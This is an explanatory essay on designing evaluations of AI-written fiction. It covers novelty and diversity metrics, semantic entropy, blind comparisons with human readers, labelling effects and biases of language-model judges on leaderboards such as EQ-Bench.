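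Novelty and diversity are easy to confuse. A model that writes the same unusual story every time, such as the one about the late mother in the piano, has high novelty but no diversity. A model that retells a different fairy tale every time produces varied stories, but they aren't new.

DeepSeek-V3 had the highest overall score, 0.695 out of 1. The large commercial and DeepSeek models scored higher than the smaller open ones on writing and reasoning but had almost no advantage on the psychology tests, perhaps because their developers hadn't trained them for those. All of these models are now old, so the finding about the metrics is more useful.

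Models that did well on one quality metric tended to do well on the others, and the same was true of the diversity metrics. The novelty metrics often correlated weakly or negatively with each other and with the other metrics. For example, models that wrote more surprising short stories were, if anything, slightly less likely to solve programming problems in unusual ways (a correlation of −0.25). With only 17 models, a correlation that small could easily be due to chance, but if novelty were a single ability, the correlation should have been clearly positive.

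Hou and colleagues attribute the disagreement between metrics to what each one compares an output with. One compares a text with the web, another a proof with known proofs, and another a use for a bottle with the obvious uses. They consider the disagreement a strength of their framework, because each metric covers something the others miss. They may be right, but metrics that mostly measured noise would also disagree. Researchers should add a metric to an average only after showing that its scores match people's judgments of the kind of novelty it is meant to measure.

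A fiction test should report how much the model's stories differ from published books separately from how much they differ from each other. It should never use a score for unusual computer code as evidence about either.

### Semantic entropy

Sen, Chun and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, tried to measure variety in the same way for very different kinds of work. Their framework, presented at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, has 300 problems each for practical problem-solving with everyday objects, research ideas, and fiction. The fiction task gives a model the first and last sentences of a story and asks it to write what comes between.

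The model writes the story in steps. At each step it produces ten possible continuations, and software groups those with the same meaning. The score, semantic entropy, is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. This formula also appears in the effective number of plots, but here pᵢ depends on the probabilities the model assigned to the continuations in group i. The most probable continuation then becomes part of the story, and the process repeats. A panel of language models separately judges whether the finished story is coherent and realistic and completes its plot.

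On 50 practical problems, semantic entropy matched people's judgments of which model had the broader range of ideas more closely than four other measures did. Its agreement score was 0.56, against 0.49 for cosine similarity. The team didn't repeat this check for fiction.

The fiction results cover only three models, one of them in two modes:

| Model | Semantic entropy | Judges' overall score (0 to 1) |
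|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.17 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.89 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3 32B, with reasoning | 2.19 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3 32B, without reasoning | 2.19 | 0.38 |

With ten continuations and natural logarithms, semantic entropy can't exceed ln 10, or about 2.30, so three of the four results are close to the maximum. Across all three kinds of work, Sen and colleagues found only weak correlations between entropy and the judges' scores, and they conclude that variety and task fulfilment are separate abilities. They may be right, but entropy scores in such a narrow range would correlate weakly with almost any other measure.

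The measure can also miss repeated plots in stories, because it records how many ways a model might continue from a given point, and ten different next steps can lead to the same ending. The piano tuner might open the letter, hide it, burn half of it or take it to a priest, and still learn on the last page that his mother wrote it. A tester interested in plots has to compare finished stories. The fiction prompts are also a doubtful choice, since they come from BookMIA, a dataset for detecting which books a model trained on.

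### Three tasks proposed by Gwern

Gwern suggested more than a dozen automatic tests that would penalize mode collapse. The proposals include no results, but they are more inventive than most published benchmarks, and three suit fiction well.

In the Telephone Game, a model expands a summary into a story, summarises the story, expands the new summary, and so on. The score is the number of rounds before two successive stories are identical, on the theory that a collapsed model will quickly settle on one story. A developer could inflate the score by training the model to change one small detail per round, such as the colour of a coat. Gwern allows for a looser test of sameness, which would treat such stories as identical. But a model that summarises badly could still score well, because a story that loses half its plot every round also keeps changing.

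Quilting gives the model a shuffled set of fragments, such as short quotations or ideas, and asks it to choose some and write a story from them. A model scores well if it chooses different fragments each time and its stories also differ. A model can easily game the first part by learning to pick at random, since there are 15,504 ways to choose five fragments from 20. It could then mention all five in passing and tell its usual story. The score for how much the stories differ is meant to prevent this, so it should measure differences in plot rather than wording, because the wording would vary with the fragments anyway.

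In the Style Laboratory, each model invents a new literary style and describes it. All the models then write the same story twice, once normally and once in the new style, and the inventor scores well if the two versions are very different. The quickest way to score well is to invent a terrible style. For example, "Write every sentence backwards" is clear, easy to follow and would make the two versions very different, but the stories would be very hard to read.

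### Random text is varied too

The backwards style suggests an objection to every measure of variety. Random text is more varied than any literature, so a test that rewards variety seems to reward nonsense.

*Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) cites an earlier study in which words drawn at random from a dictionary database generally scored higher than GPT-4 on the Divergent Association Task. *NoveltyBench* shows a milder mismatch between variety and quality. The most varied of its 20 models was Llama 3.2 1B, a tiny model with 6.74 distinct answers out of ten, but its utility score, which also accounts for quality, was 2.81, below GPT-4o's 3.27. Another small model, Gemma 2 2B, had the highest utility score, 4.63, so variety doesn't always come at the expense of quality.

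A test can answer the objection by counting variety only among stories that are good enough to read. Multiplying quality by variety, or adding them up as the utility score does, isn't strict enough. Ten different stories that each deserve 2 out of 10 would get a utility of 2, which beats model A's 1.57 for a single plot that deserves 7. With a minimum quality score of 6, none of the ten bad stories would count.

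If 90 of one model's 100 stories meet a minimum standard and only 20 of another's do, the first model will probably show more plots because more of its stories are counted. The tester can instead keep requesting stories from each model until 20 pass, count the different plots among those 20, and report how many attempts each model needed. This measures how varied a model's passing stories are even if only one in five passes, and the number of attempts shows how reliable the model is.

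The preregistered plan should state the quality threshold, which shouldn't be too high. Sen and colleagues admit that their automatic judges may mark down unconventional answers because they depart from familiar patterns, and human readers can make the same mistake. If only stories that score 9 out of 10 pass, the strangest ones may be excluded before anyone counts them. It's safer to ask whether readers could follow the story and wanted to finish it.

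## Running a blind comparison with human readers

The test also needs people to read human and AI stories without knowing which is which, because software can count plots but can't establish that a story is worth reading. Careful studies of this kind have reached opposite results, and much of the difference probably comes from choices the researchers made before anybody started reading.

### Choosing the human writers

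Students are easier to beat than professionals. *I, ChatGPT* (Appel, Malecki and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT with 100 students at a German university, who wrote for course credit and may never have wanted to write fiction. Each had 50 minutes to write an entertaining story of up to 400 words on a topic such as "a creative saleswoman".

Famous authors aren't automatically strong opponents. In August 2025 the fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence set four very short stories by ChatGPT against four by himself, Robin Hobb, Janny Wurts and Miles Cameron, who have sold about 15 million books between them. *The AI vs authors results! (part 2)* (Lawrence, 2025) reports that voters gave the AI stories a higher average rating and that their favourite story was by AI. But these authors mostly write long series, and Lawrence's post introducing the test (2025) mentions that another author declined to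 take part because short fiction wasn't their strength. Thing of Things' *AIs can beat human fiction writers because humans are bad at writing* argues that only one of the eight stories, written by a human, was competent, and that the vote mostly shows how bad people are at writing and judging fiction this short.

Writers who are trained in the form and have enough time and pay are a better choice. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, a study in which models imitated well-known authors, Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon hired 28 writers from leading American MFA programmes (the MFA is the usual graduate degree in creative writing). They paid $75 for each excerpt of up to 450 words and set no deadline. Several of these writers have since won fellowships or signed contracts with major publishers.

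The tester also has to make sure that people really wrote the human stories. Appel and colleagues had the students work on computers without internet access while a supervisor watched for phones. Supervision like this is practical for 50 minutes but not for a month, so a tester who gives novelists a realistic amount of time has to rely partly on trust, perhaps backed by their notes and early drafts.

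### Matching the stories

The human writers and the AI system should have the same task and the same information. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon gave writers and models identical prompts, each with 20 excerpts by the author they were to imitate, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what should happen. This made the texts easy to compare, but neither the writers nor the models had to invent a plot.

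A shared word limit doesn't guarantee stories of the same length. In the experiment by Appel and colleagues, the students averaged 406 words and ChatGPT averaged 318. Longer stories were slightly more absorbing (a correlation of 0.11), although the researchers attributed the students' advantage to their greater use of personal pronouns, not to length. A tester can avoid the question of length by requiring every story to be, say, 380 to 420 words.

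Stories that break the rules should also be handled the same way whether a human or an AI wrote them. Nine of the students forgot to add a title and one wrote far too much, so Appel and colleagues recruited ten more students to write replacements. All of ChatGPT's stories followed the instructions, so readers missed only human failures. A missing title hardly matters, but if a third of the human writers had missed the point of the brief, replacing their stories would have hidden an important result.

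Some researchers match stories more closely by having a model write its own version of a human story. *Bot or not* (Sears and Weisberg, 2026) used three human stories and three that ChatGPT generated from them, according to *国外一项研究显示，AI生成小说的沉浸感更受欢迎* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 新京报. The New York Times did something similar for a public quiz in March 2026. According to the quiz instructions, reproduced in Briefly's *Who's a Better Writer*, AI chose an existing piece of strong writing and wrote its own version.

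As with the summaries of Vara's novel, a person had already invented the material, so readers were mostly judging the AI's prose. The quiz also let the AI choose the human passages it was compared with, and it may have chosen ones that suited it.

### How many stories

Sears and Weisberg had 1,682 people each read one of the six stories. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026) reports that readers rated the AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for how engaging they were. About 280 people read each story, so the average ratings for these six stories are very precise.

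We know much less about AI stories in general, because there were only three pairs. Suppose AI and human stories are equally good on average, so that either story in a pair is equally likely to be better. The AI story will still be better in all three pairs one time in eight, however many readers take part.

Appel and colleagues had less than a quarter as many readers, but their experiment is better evidence about the two groups of writers it compared. Each of the 380 readers read one of 200 stories, 100 by students and 100 by ChatGPT. About two opinions per story reveal very little about any one story, but differences between individual stories largely average out over a hundred of them. The researchers calculated in advance how many texts they needed, as well as how many readers, which is good practice but rare.

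On seven-point scales, readers rated the students' stories more absorbing than ChatGPT's (4.90 against 4.65). They rated the two sets about equally for novelty, enjoyment and how thought-provoking they were. The difference in absorption was barely statistically significant and was one of four main comparisons, so it could be due to chance. The study used a 2023 version of ChatGPT, GPT-3.5, so its design is now more useful than its result.

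Public votes attract far more readers but don't test more stories. Over 86,000 people took the New York Times quiz, and 54% preferred the AI-generated text, according to Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon. With that many readers, the sampling error is a fraction of a percentage point, but a different set of passages could easily have produced 46%.

Lawrence's test had about 3,000 votes on whether a human wrote story 1 but only 1,129 ratings for story 8, so only readers patient enough to reach the last story judged it. Voting also stayed open after he posted the answers. Azath Vitr (2025), in *Algorithms and automation*, quotes early results with 964 votes on story 1, so about two-thirds of the votes on that story must have arrived when anyone could look up who wrote it. Lawrence says the test wasn't scientifically rigorous.

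| Study | Human writers | Texts | Readers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appel and colleagues | Students | 100 human, 100 AI | 380 | Human stories slightly more absorbing, otherwise no clear difference |
| Sears and Weisberg | Authors of three short stories | 3 human, 3 AI | 1,682 | AI stories rated higher |
| Lawrence | Fantasy novelists | 4 human, 4 AI | 1,129 to about 3,000 votes per question | AI stories rated higher on average |
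| New York Times quiz | Authors of existing strong passages | Pairs in a short quiz | Over 86,000 | 54% preferred AI |
| Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon | MFA writers | 150 pairs with prompting, 90 with fine-tuning | 28 experts, 516 general readers | Depends on the readers and the model |

### Which readers

Expert readers and general readers can give opposite verdicts on the same texts. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon had both groups judge excerpts in the styles of 50 authors, including Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Ernest Hemingway. In the first part of the study, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro generated excerpts from prompts alone. The second part used versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned on the work of 30 of these authors.

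The researchers paired each human excerpt with one AI excerpt in the same author's style. Three experts and about 20 general readers saw each pair in random order, chose the better-written excerpt, and explained their choice in two or three sentences. The general readers were college-educated native speakers of English. The researchers screened out people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison or used AI to write their explanations.

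They report the results as odds ratios. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If readers pick the AI excerpt 70% of the time, the odds of an AI pick are 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.33, and the odds of a human pick are 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. The study's odds ratio divides the first number by the second, which gives about 5.4. A ratio above 1 favours the AI, and a ratio below 1 favours the humans. In a choice between two texts, with an AI win rate of p, it works out as

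odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

Squaring makes the ratios look more dramatic than the win rates. Someone who took 5.42 to mean 5.42 AI wins for every human win would calculate a win rate of 84%, but the study's estimate is 70%. The table converts the ratios for writing quality to win rates.

| AI excerpts | Readers | Odds ratio | AI win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting alone | Experts | 0.13 | 27% | 20–35% |
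| Prompting alone | General readers | 1.82 | 57% | 55–59% |
| Fine-tuned | Experts | 1.87 | 58% | 52–63% |
| Fine-tuned | General readers | 5.42 | 70% | 68–72% |

With prompting alone, experts strongly preferred the human excerpts, while general readers mildly preferred the AI's. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI's.

The experts' preference for fine-tuned AI is less certain than its interval suggests. The interval accounts for each reader judging many pairs, but not for readers agreeing about particular excerpts, which is the clustering problem from the worked example with 60 briefs. These experts agreed a lot, and a rough correction for that widens the interval to between 49% and 67%, so they may have had no preference. Each fine-tuned model also contributed only one excerpt, which was compared with all three human excerpts for its author. The experts had clearly stopped preferring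 the human excerpts, but the evidence that they preferred the AI's is weak.

The AI excerpt won more than half the votes for 28 of the 30 authors, which is strong evidence that the overall preference doesn't come from a few lucky excerpts. But seven-eighths of those votes came from general readers, so this doesn't establish which excerpts the experts preferred.

The expert readers had also written the human excerpts. Nobody judged their own work, but they had similar training, and some may have recognised a classmate's habits. They also had a reason to hope the humans would win. All of this would favour the human excerpts, so it casts more doubt on the experts' rejection of prompted AI than on their later change of mind.

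All three models date from 2024 and are far less capable than those of December 2026, so the 27% figure is very weak evidence of how experts would judge a current model with a good prompt.

### Agreement among readers

Researchers usually measure agreement with a statistic called kappa. Two people who choose at random will still agree about half the time, so kappa counts only agreement beyond chance:

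κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when readers always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. With prompting alone, kappa for writing quality was 0.41 among experts and 0.08 among general readers. Given their win rates, these values imply that two experts picked the same excerpt about 77% of the time, compared with 61% by chance, and two general readers did so about 55% of the time, compared with 51% by chance.

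It would be a mistake to conclude that the general readers' votes were just noise. Many weak opinions can add up to a reliable one. If r is the agreement between two readers, the reliability of the average of k readers is roughly

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

This estimates how closely the panel's scores would match those of another panel of the same kind. With kappa in place of r, the reliability is 0.68 for three experts and 0.62 for 19 general readers. The two panels in the study were therefore almost equally consistent, even though the general readers hardly agreed with each other.

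### Do experts detect quality or have different tastes?

The split may arise because experts notice faults that general readers miss. The more confidently the AI-detection program Pangram flagged a prompted excerpt as machine-written, the less often experts chose it, and clichés accounted for about 16% of this effect. General readers weren't put off in the same way. This makes sense if experts read more, because a phrase only becomes a cliché to someone who has seen it many times. If this explanation is right, general readers would come to agree with the experts after reading enough AI prose.

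The other explanation is that the two groups like different things. Agreement among experts shows that they share a standard, but not that the standard is right. People who studied in similar programmes have probably learned to admire similar prose. A general reader who prefers a clear story with plenty of feeling isn't making a mistake. The consistency of the general readers' panels also makes it less likely that they failed to see a difference.

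The fine-tuning results don't show which of these explanations is right. Fine-tuning removed most of the signs that Pangram uses to detect AI writing (it flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones), and the experts' objections largely disappeared. The experts may have been responding to better writing, or the AI may have matched their taste.

A tester could learn more by having general readers judge the same pairs before and after a month of reading both kinds of fiction. If their choices move towards the experts', the experts probably noticed something real. If they don't, a difference in taste is a more likely explanation.

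Which readers to use depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that ordinary readers will enjoy a model's stories, their preferences decide it, even if every creative-writing teacher disagrees. If the claim is that the model can write for a literary magazine, the experts' preferences matter more. In both cases, the two groups' results should be reported separately, because averaging the 27% and the 57% gives 42%, which describes neither group.

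### What readers are told

People think less of a story when they believe that AI wrote it. Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans tested this in 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, described in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026). They changed only what participants were told about a text's author. Labeling the text as AI-written lowered ratings of poems and stories, in first and third person, about humans, animals and robots.

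The researchers then tried to get rid of the effect by having people read articles about how capable AI is, and by giving the program a name and a gender. Neither reliably helped. Describing AI as a tool used by a human writer didn't help either, even when the text was really an award-winning short story by a person.

Other experiments had similar results. University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) reports that an AI label lowered ratings whether a person or a program wrote the story. Wouter Haverals and Meredith Martin asked 556 people which of two texts better captured a particular style, and sometimes swapped the labels. Princeton CDH's *Everyone prefers human writers even AI* (2025) reports that the same text got significantly different ratings depending on its supposed author. Haverals and Martin's paper, *Everyone prefers human writers, including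 AI* (2025), cites similar effects for journalism, paintings and music.

Raj points out that his experiments don't address the quality of AI writing, because the text never changed. Sears and Weisberg varied both the text and the label. They told half their readers that a human had written the story and the other half that ChatGPT had, regardless of who actually wrote it. Comparing readers who got different labels shows the effect of the label, and comparing AI stories with human ones shows the effect of the text. Readers preferred the AI stories, but they also preferred stories they thought were human. The highest ratings therefore went to AI stories falsely labeled as human, as The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reports.

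A test of quality should not tell readers whether a story was written by a person or an AI, but hiding this doesn't help if they can guess. An expert who recognises a chatbot's style in the opening sentence may mark the story down just as if it had been labelled. This could explain part of the experts' dislike of prompted AI, although they may just have disliked the prose.

Appel and colleagues dealt sensibly with guessing by not mentioning AI until the end of the survey, when they asked whether a computer program might have written the story. Readers who suspected AI had found their story less absorbing, but they were asked about AI after reading, so boredom may have caused the suspicion. Lawrence and the New York Times told people from the start that some of the texts were by AI, which encourages readers to look for clues instead of reading the story.

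### What readers are asked

The wording of the question can change the result. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon also showed readers the author's original passage and asked which excerpt was closer to it in style. With prompting alone, general readers picked the AI excerpt 51% of the time for style and 57% for quality. After fine-tuning, they picked it 80% of the time for style and 70% for quality.

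Neither question measures originality. A tester who wants to know whether readers find a story new has to ask them separately, and still needs the searches for earlier versions.

A pairwise comparison is easy for readers because they don't have to decide what 7 out of 10 means. But it always produces a winner, even when both stories are dreadful. Thing of Things seems to treat Lawrence's test as an example of this. Asking readers one more question fixes the problem: "Would you have finished this story if nobody had paid you to?"

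### Structured methods for experts

The consensual assessment technique, which Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982, is a well-established method in psychology for asking experts about creativity. It assumes that a product is creative to the extent that suitable observers independently agree it is. For fiction, those observers are people who know fiction well, such as editors and novelists.

The tester gives these judges no training and no definition of creativity. Each judge reads the stories in a different random order, without discussing them, and rates their creativity relative to one another, not to an ideal. The judges also rate technical skill, so the tester can check whether they mean anything more by "creative" than "well written". The tester averages the scores only after checking that the judges agree.

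Blind comparison suits a test of AI fiction because there is no published checklist for a developer to train on. However, scores are hard to compare between years, since a story gets a lower rating when the others are better. A tester can reduce this problem by including a few of the same stories in every round. The method may also be unfair to very unusual work. Boden warns that artists can fail to see what is good about something radically new, and this applies to judges too.

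A checklist makes the experts' standards explicit. In 2024 Chakrabarty and four other researchers published the Torrance Test of Creative Writing, a set of 14 yes-or-no questions based on the categories of the older Torrance tests. One question is whether the ending feels natural and earned. Ten experts applied the test to 12 stories from *The New Yorker* and 36 by language models of the time. The AI stories passed between a tenth and a third as many questions as the *New Yorker* stories.

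That result is now outdated, but the questions still help show what a weak story lacks. They are less useful for ranking, because developers can train a model to satisfy 14 known questions. A story could also pass most of them and still bore readers.

Experts also score the models on Hemingway-bench, a leaderboard by Surge AI, which supplies human feedback to AI developers. Screenwriters, poets, copyeditors and other writers on Surge AI's platform made more than 5,000 blind comparisons. Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 took the top three places, though their developers now have newer models. The leaderboard compares models only with each other, so it can't show how they would do against a human writer. It also covers business documents and emails to landlords, so the best model overall may not be the best at fiction.

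Surge AI argues that judging writing well takes skilled people and time. That is plausible, but the company sells the services of skilled people. A tester should give Surge AI's ranking more weight if judges the company didn't choose reach the same result.

### "Cannot tell them apart" and "equally good"

Readers' failure to spot AI stories isn't proof that the stories are as good as human ones, though news reports often treat it that way. People who have no idea which of two stories is by AI may still strongly prefer one of them. Readers can also tell two writers apart and think them equally good, as many do with Virginia Woolf and Ernest Hemingway.

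Sears and Weisberg found something like the second case. In two further experiments, people read human and AI stories and guessed who wrote each one. They did no better than chance, but if the first experiment is right, readers liked the AI stories more.

Readers can score at chance level even when they have definite opinions. Lawrence's voters were right about three of his eight stories, wrong about three and undecided about two. Large majorities correctly thought that Lawrence's own story was by a human and wrongly thought that Wurts's was by AI. The voters seem to have shared a theory of what AI writing looks like, but it didn't help them guess better than chance.

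Some readers are better at guessing which stories an AI wrote. Sears and Weisberg found that people who said they knew a lot about AI did better, but people who said the same about literature did not. In the experiment by Appel and colleagues, only frequent chatbot users tended to identify the AI stories correctly. Readers may therefore get better at this as more of them use chatbots, though the task may also get harder as the models improve.

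A claim that AI and human stories are equally good needs its own evidence and a margin that the tester sets in advance. In the experiment by Appel and colleagues, the 95% interval for the difference in enjoyment ran from about a quarter of a standard deviation in ChatGPT's favour to about a sixth in the students' favour. This rules out a large difference in either direction and would support a claim of equality with a margin of 0.3 standard deviations, but not with a margin of 0.1.

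Most of these readers also saw only one story or a handful, which makes it hard to notice a model's habits. A reader might believe that a person invented one lighthouse keeper called Elias, but would probably grow suspicious by the third. A fairer test of whether people can tell a model's stories from human ones would give each reader ten stories by the same model and ten by ten different people.

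## Using language models as judges

Human readers are too slow and expensive to compare dozens of models every few weeks, so several public leaderboards for fiction use automatic judges. A full evaluation of one model on EQ-Bench Creative Writing v3 costs about $10, according to the Japanese guide *Creative Writing v3ってなんだ?*. The saving is worthwhile only if the judge's verdicts match those of human readers.

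### Rubric scores and pairwise comparisons

An automatic judge is an ordinary language model prompted to evaluate stories. For a rubric score, the prompt contains the brief, one story, a list of criteria and a scale, such as 0 to 10 for a coherent plot. The judge generates a number for each criterion as ordinary text, and software averages the numbers. For a pairwise comparison, the prompt contains two stories written to the same brief, and the judge picks the better one.

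Rubric scores are easier to compare between years, as long as the judge model stays the same. But judges tend to use only a small part of the scale. The judge in the study by Tutone and colleagues gave every AI story 5 out of 5 for creativity, so it couldn't have ranked the five models that wrote them. A pairwise comparison makes the judge choose between two stories that would both get a 5.

EQ-Bench's *Judgemark*, an older test of the judges themselves, used the harder format. Each judge scored stories by 19 models on 36 narrow criteria. A judge's result depended on how closely its scores matched two general rankings of the models and how clearly they separated the models. Neither measure used people's ratings of the stories, so a judge could do well by giving high marks to generally capable models, even if readers would have found those models' stories dull.

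### From comparisons to a ranking

A leaderboard has to turn thousands of verdicts into one number per model. The usual method is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, which gives each model a strength s and assumes that

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

Software then finds the strengths that make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible. Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo devised for chess players, express the same relationship on another scale. If A and B have ratings R_A and R_B,

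P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Suppose A's rating is 1600 and B's is 1500. The exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56. A's expected win rate is therefore 1/1.56, or 64%. Other gaps convert as follows:

| Rating gap | Expected win rate of the higher-rated model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 28 | 54% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

Chess's Elo system updates players' ratings after every game and awards more points for beating a stronger opponent. Updating this way suits people because they improve and decline. A fixed version of a model doesn't change, so its rating shouldn't depend on the order of its comparisons. Fitting all the verdicts at once removes that dependence. EQ-Bench does this for its test of emotional intelligence, using a Bradley-Terry calculation to produce its "Elo score".

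Both methods assume that one number per model is enough to predict win rates. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, A should beat C 76% of the time. But a judge might prefer A's jokes to B's plots, B's plots to C's atmosphere, and C's atmosphere to A's jokes, and then no set of ratings would fit all three preferences. A tester can check for this by comparing the predicted win rates with the recorded ones.

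Ratings are also purely relative. If every model on a leaderboard got worse by the same amount overnight, the ratings wouldn't move.

### EQ-Bench Creative Writing v3

EQ-Bench replaced the second version of its fiction benchmark because the judge could no longer tell the best models apart. The third version is meant to expose models' weaknesses. Its briefs require things that are hard for them, such as humour, romance, movement through a physical space, and narrators who are animals or objects.

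Each model writes three stories for each of 32 briefs. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, first scores each story against a rubric, which gives the model a provisional rating. The judge then compares the model's stories with those of models that have similar ratings, because comparing the best models with the worst would reveal little. For each of nine criteria, it picks a winner and marks the size of the win with one to five plus signs. Glicko, a rating system related to Elo, uses these results to calculate a new rating, with larger wins counting for more. The process repeats until the ratings settle.

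The final scale fixes DeepSeek-R1 at 1500 and a small model, ministral-3b, at 200, which keeps scores steady as new models are added. But the leaderboard stretches the scale to fit these two points and gives extra weight to large wins, so a 100-point gap may not correspond to a 64% win rate.

*Creative Writing v3ってなんだ?* lists four biases that the Creative Writing v3 benchmark tries to control. Judges tend to favour longer stories, so the software cuts each one to 4,000 characters. It also controls for the order in which the judge sees the stories. Two of the criteria penalise showy vocabulary and overloaded metaphors, because judges are easily impressed by both.

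Cutting the text to four thousand characters, roughly 700 words of English, removes the ending of any longer story, so the judge can't give a model credit for ending it well.

EQ-Bench lists several biases it doesn't control. The judge, a Claude model, may prefer its own writing, which could also help other Claude models. It may give lower scores to models that lean towards erotica and reward the stock phrases that language models overuse. It may also favour either cheerful or gloomy stories, but nobody has established which. Wombatech's *Exploring the Art of AI* notes that the whole benchmark depends on one judge's taste.

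Separate columns on the leaderboard show how often a model repeats words and phrases, and how often it uses expressions typical of AI writing. These would detect a model that names every hero Elias, but not one that gives every story the same twist. Only one of the nine criteria directly covers originality, and it combines originality with interest. A high place on this leaderboard is therefore evidence that Claude Sonnet 4 rates a model's prose above that of other models. It is weak evidence that the stories are original, and no evidence about how they compare with human ones.

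### Lech Mazur's story benchmark

Mazur's benchmark, which gives each story ten randomly drawn elements, has more briefs and more judges. According to Epoch AI, each model in the original version wrote 500 stories of about 400 to 500 words. Seven language models graded every story on 16 questions, and the model's score was its average grade on a scale from 0 to 10.

The questions covered six general qualities, including plot, atmosphere and originality, and how well the story used each of its ten elements. Most of the 16 questions therefore seem to have been about the elements. If all 16 had equal weight, a story that lost four points for originality would lose only a quarter of a point overall. An unoriginal story could still score very well if it made good use of elements such as its beekeeper and cracked violin.

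In later versions, judges compare two stories at a time instead of giving absolute grades, probably because the best models' grades had become too similar, as happened at EQ-Bench. The verdicts go into a Thurstone model, which resembles Bradley-Terry but assumes that the quality of each AI model's stories follows a bell curve around an average. A rating of zero is the average for the models in the pool.

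This change made the results unusable for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. The index needs scores that stay comparable from year to year, but a Thurstone rating depends on which other models are in the pool. If ten excellent models are added, an older model's rating falls even though its stories are the same. Epoch AI therefore froze its data at the last leaderboard with absolute scores, which was published on 8 August 2025 and covered 50 models.

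Epoch AI also labels the benchmark "Flawed". It explains the freeze but gives no separate reason for the label. A score from the frozen table is a historical result and should not be compared with a rating from the newer version.

### How often judges agree with people

In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) measured how often judges agree with human readers. They collected pairs of stories from Reddit, where people post stories in reply to a prompt and other users vote on them. A judge is right if it picks the story that users preferred, so guessing would be right half the time. On 2,480 test pairs, the best ready-made judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was right 73% of the time. Judges that the team trained on another 43,827 pairs reached 78%. Sampling error with this many test pairs is less than two percentage points either way, so the difference shows that training helped.

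The trained judges learned to predict Reddit votes, though, and votes depend on several things besides quality. Readers can vote without finishing a story. Stories posted early have longer to collect votes, and stories near the top of the page get more readers. Benchmark makers can allow for some of this when they choose pairs of stories, but they can't change who votes, and people who enjoy short stories with a clever premise may not want the same things as a literary magazine editor.

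Fein and colleagues also ran an online study with newly generated stories, and the trained judges' rankings matched people's preferences more closely than the ready-made judges' did. This is better evidence for a test of AI fiction than the 78%, because the judge in such a test would have to rank the same kind of stories.

Tutone and colleagues got worse results with a rubric. On stories by people, their judge's creativity scores had a rank correlation of 0.23 with readers' scores, which means that, ignoring ties, the judge and the readers put about 62% of pairs of stories in the same order. The highest correlation was 0.31, for elaboration. For surprise it was 0.01, so the judge's score was practically no help in predicting whether a reader would be surprised.

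Readers also disagree with one another, which lowers any correlation with their ratings, so the judge's errors don't account for all of the mismatch. The two studies also used different judges and different questions. But these factors don't easily explain the contrast within Tutone and colleagues' data. The judge's creativity scores contained a little information about the human stories but none about the AI stories, which all got a 5.

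A judge can agree with experts on most pairs of stories and still rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose models A and B each write a story for each of 100 briefs, experts prefer A's story 45 times, and the judge agrees with the experts on 73 pairs. If the judge errs at the same rate whichever model the experts preferred, it will pick A about 48 times, which is close to the experts' count. But if it agrees with the experts on 43 of A's 45 wins and only 30 of B's 55, it will pick A 68 times, making the slightly weaker model appear far ahead.

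The direction of a judge's mistakes therefore matters more than their number, and researchers have found several that don't cancel out.

### Preference for their own output

Self-preference is hard to measure because a model that picks its own story may be picking the better one. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, dealt with this by comparing answers of about equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 questions each. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10. The researchers treated two answers to the same question as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other.

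The researchers first checked that each of the 20 models could recognise a much better answer. They then recorded how often each model picked its own answer from a pair of equally good ones, and subtracted a baseline measured on pairs that didn't include its own work. This removes the effects of answer position and of a general preference for certain styles.

More capable models were not reliably fairer. Some of the best at recognising quality also had a strong bias towards their own answers, so using the most powerful model available as the judge doesn't solve the problem.

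GPT-5 and Gemini differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer, about twice the gap allowed between two answers that counted as equal. Averaging their scores helps, and the sorting matched that of three human experts in about 80% of deliberately difficult cases, but some of the "equal" pairs probably weren't equal. The questions were also practical, such as how to clean a showerhead, so the size of the bias may differ for fiction.

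Asking judges to compare answers on one quality at a time, instead of giving an overall verdict, reduced their bias toward their own answers by 31.5% on average. A judge that had picked its own story in 60% of pairs where both stories were equally good would now pick it in about 57%. Separate questions take little extra effort and are worth using, but most of the bias remains.

A tester can further reduce self-preference bias by using judges from several developers and never letting a model judge a contest that includes its own stories. The tester should also publish each judge's ranking, because an average would hide a case where a model comes first with its own developer's judge and fifth with the other three.

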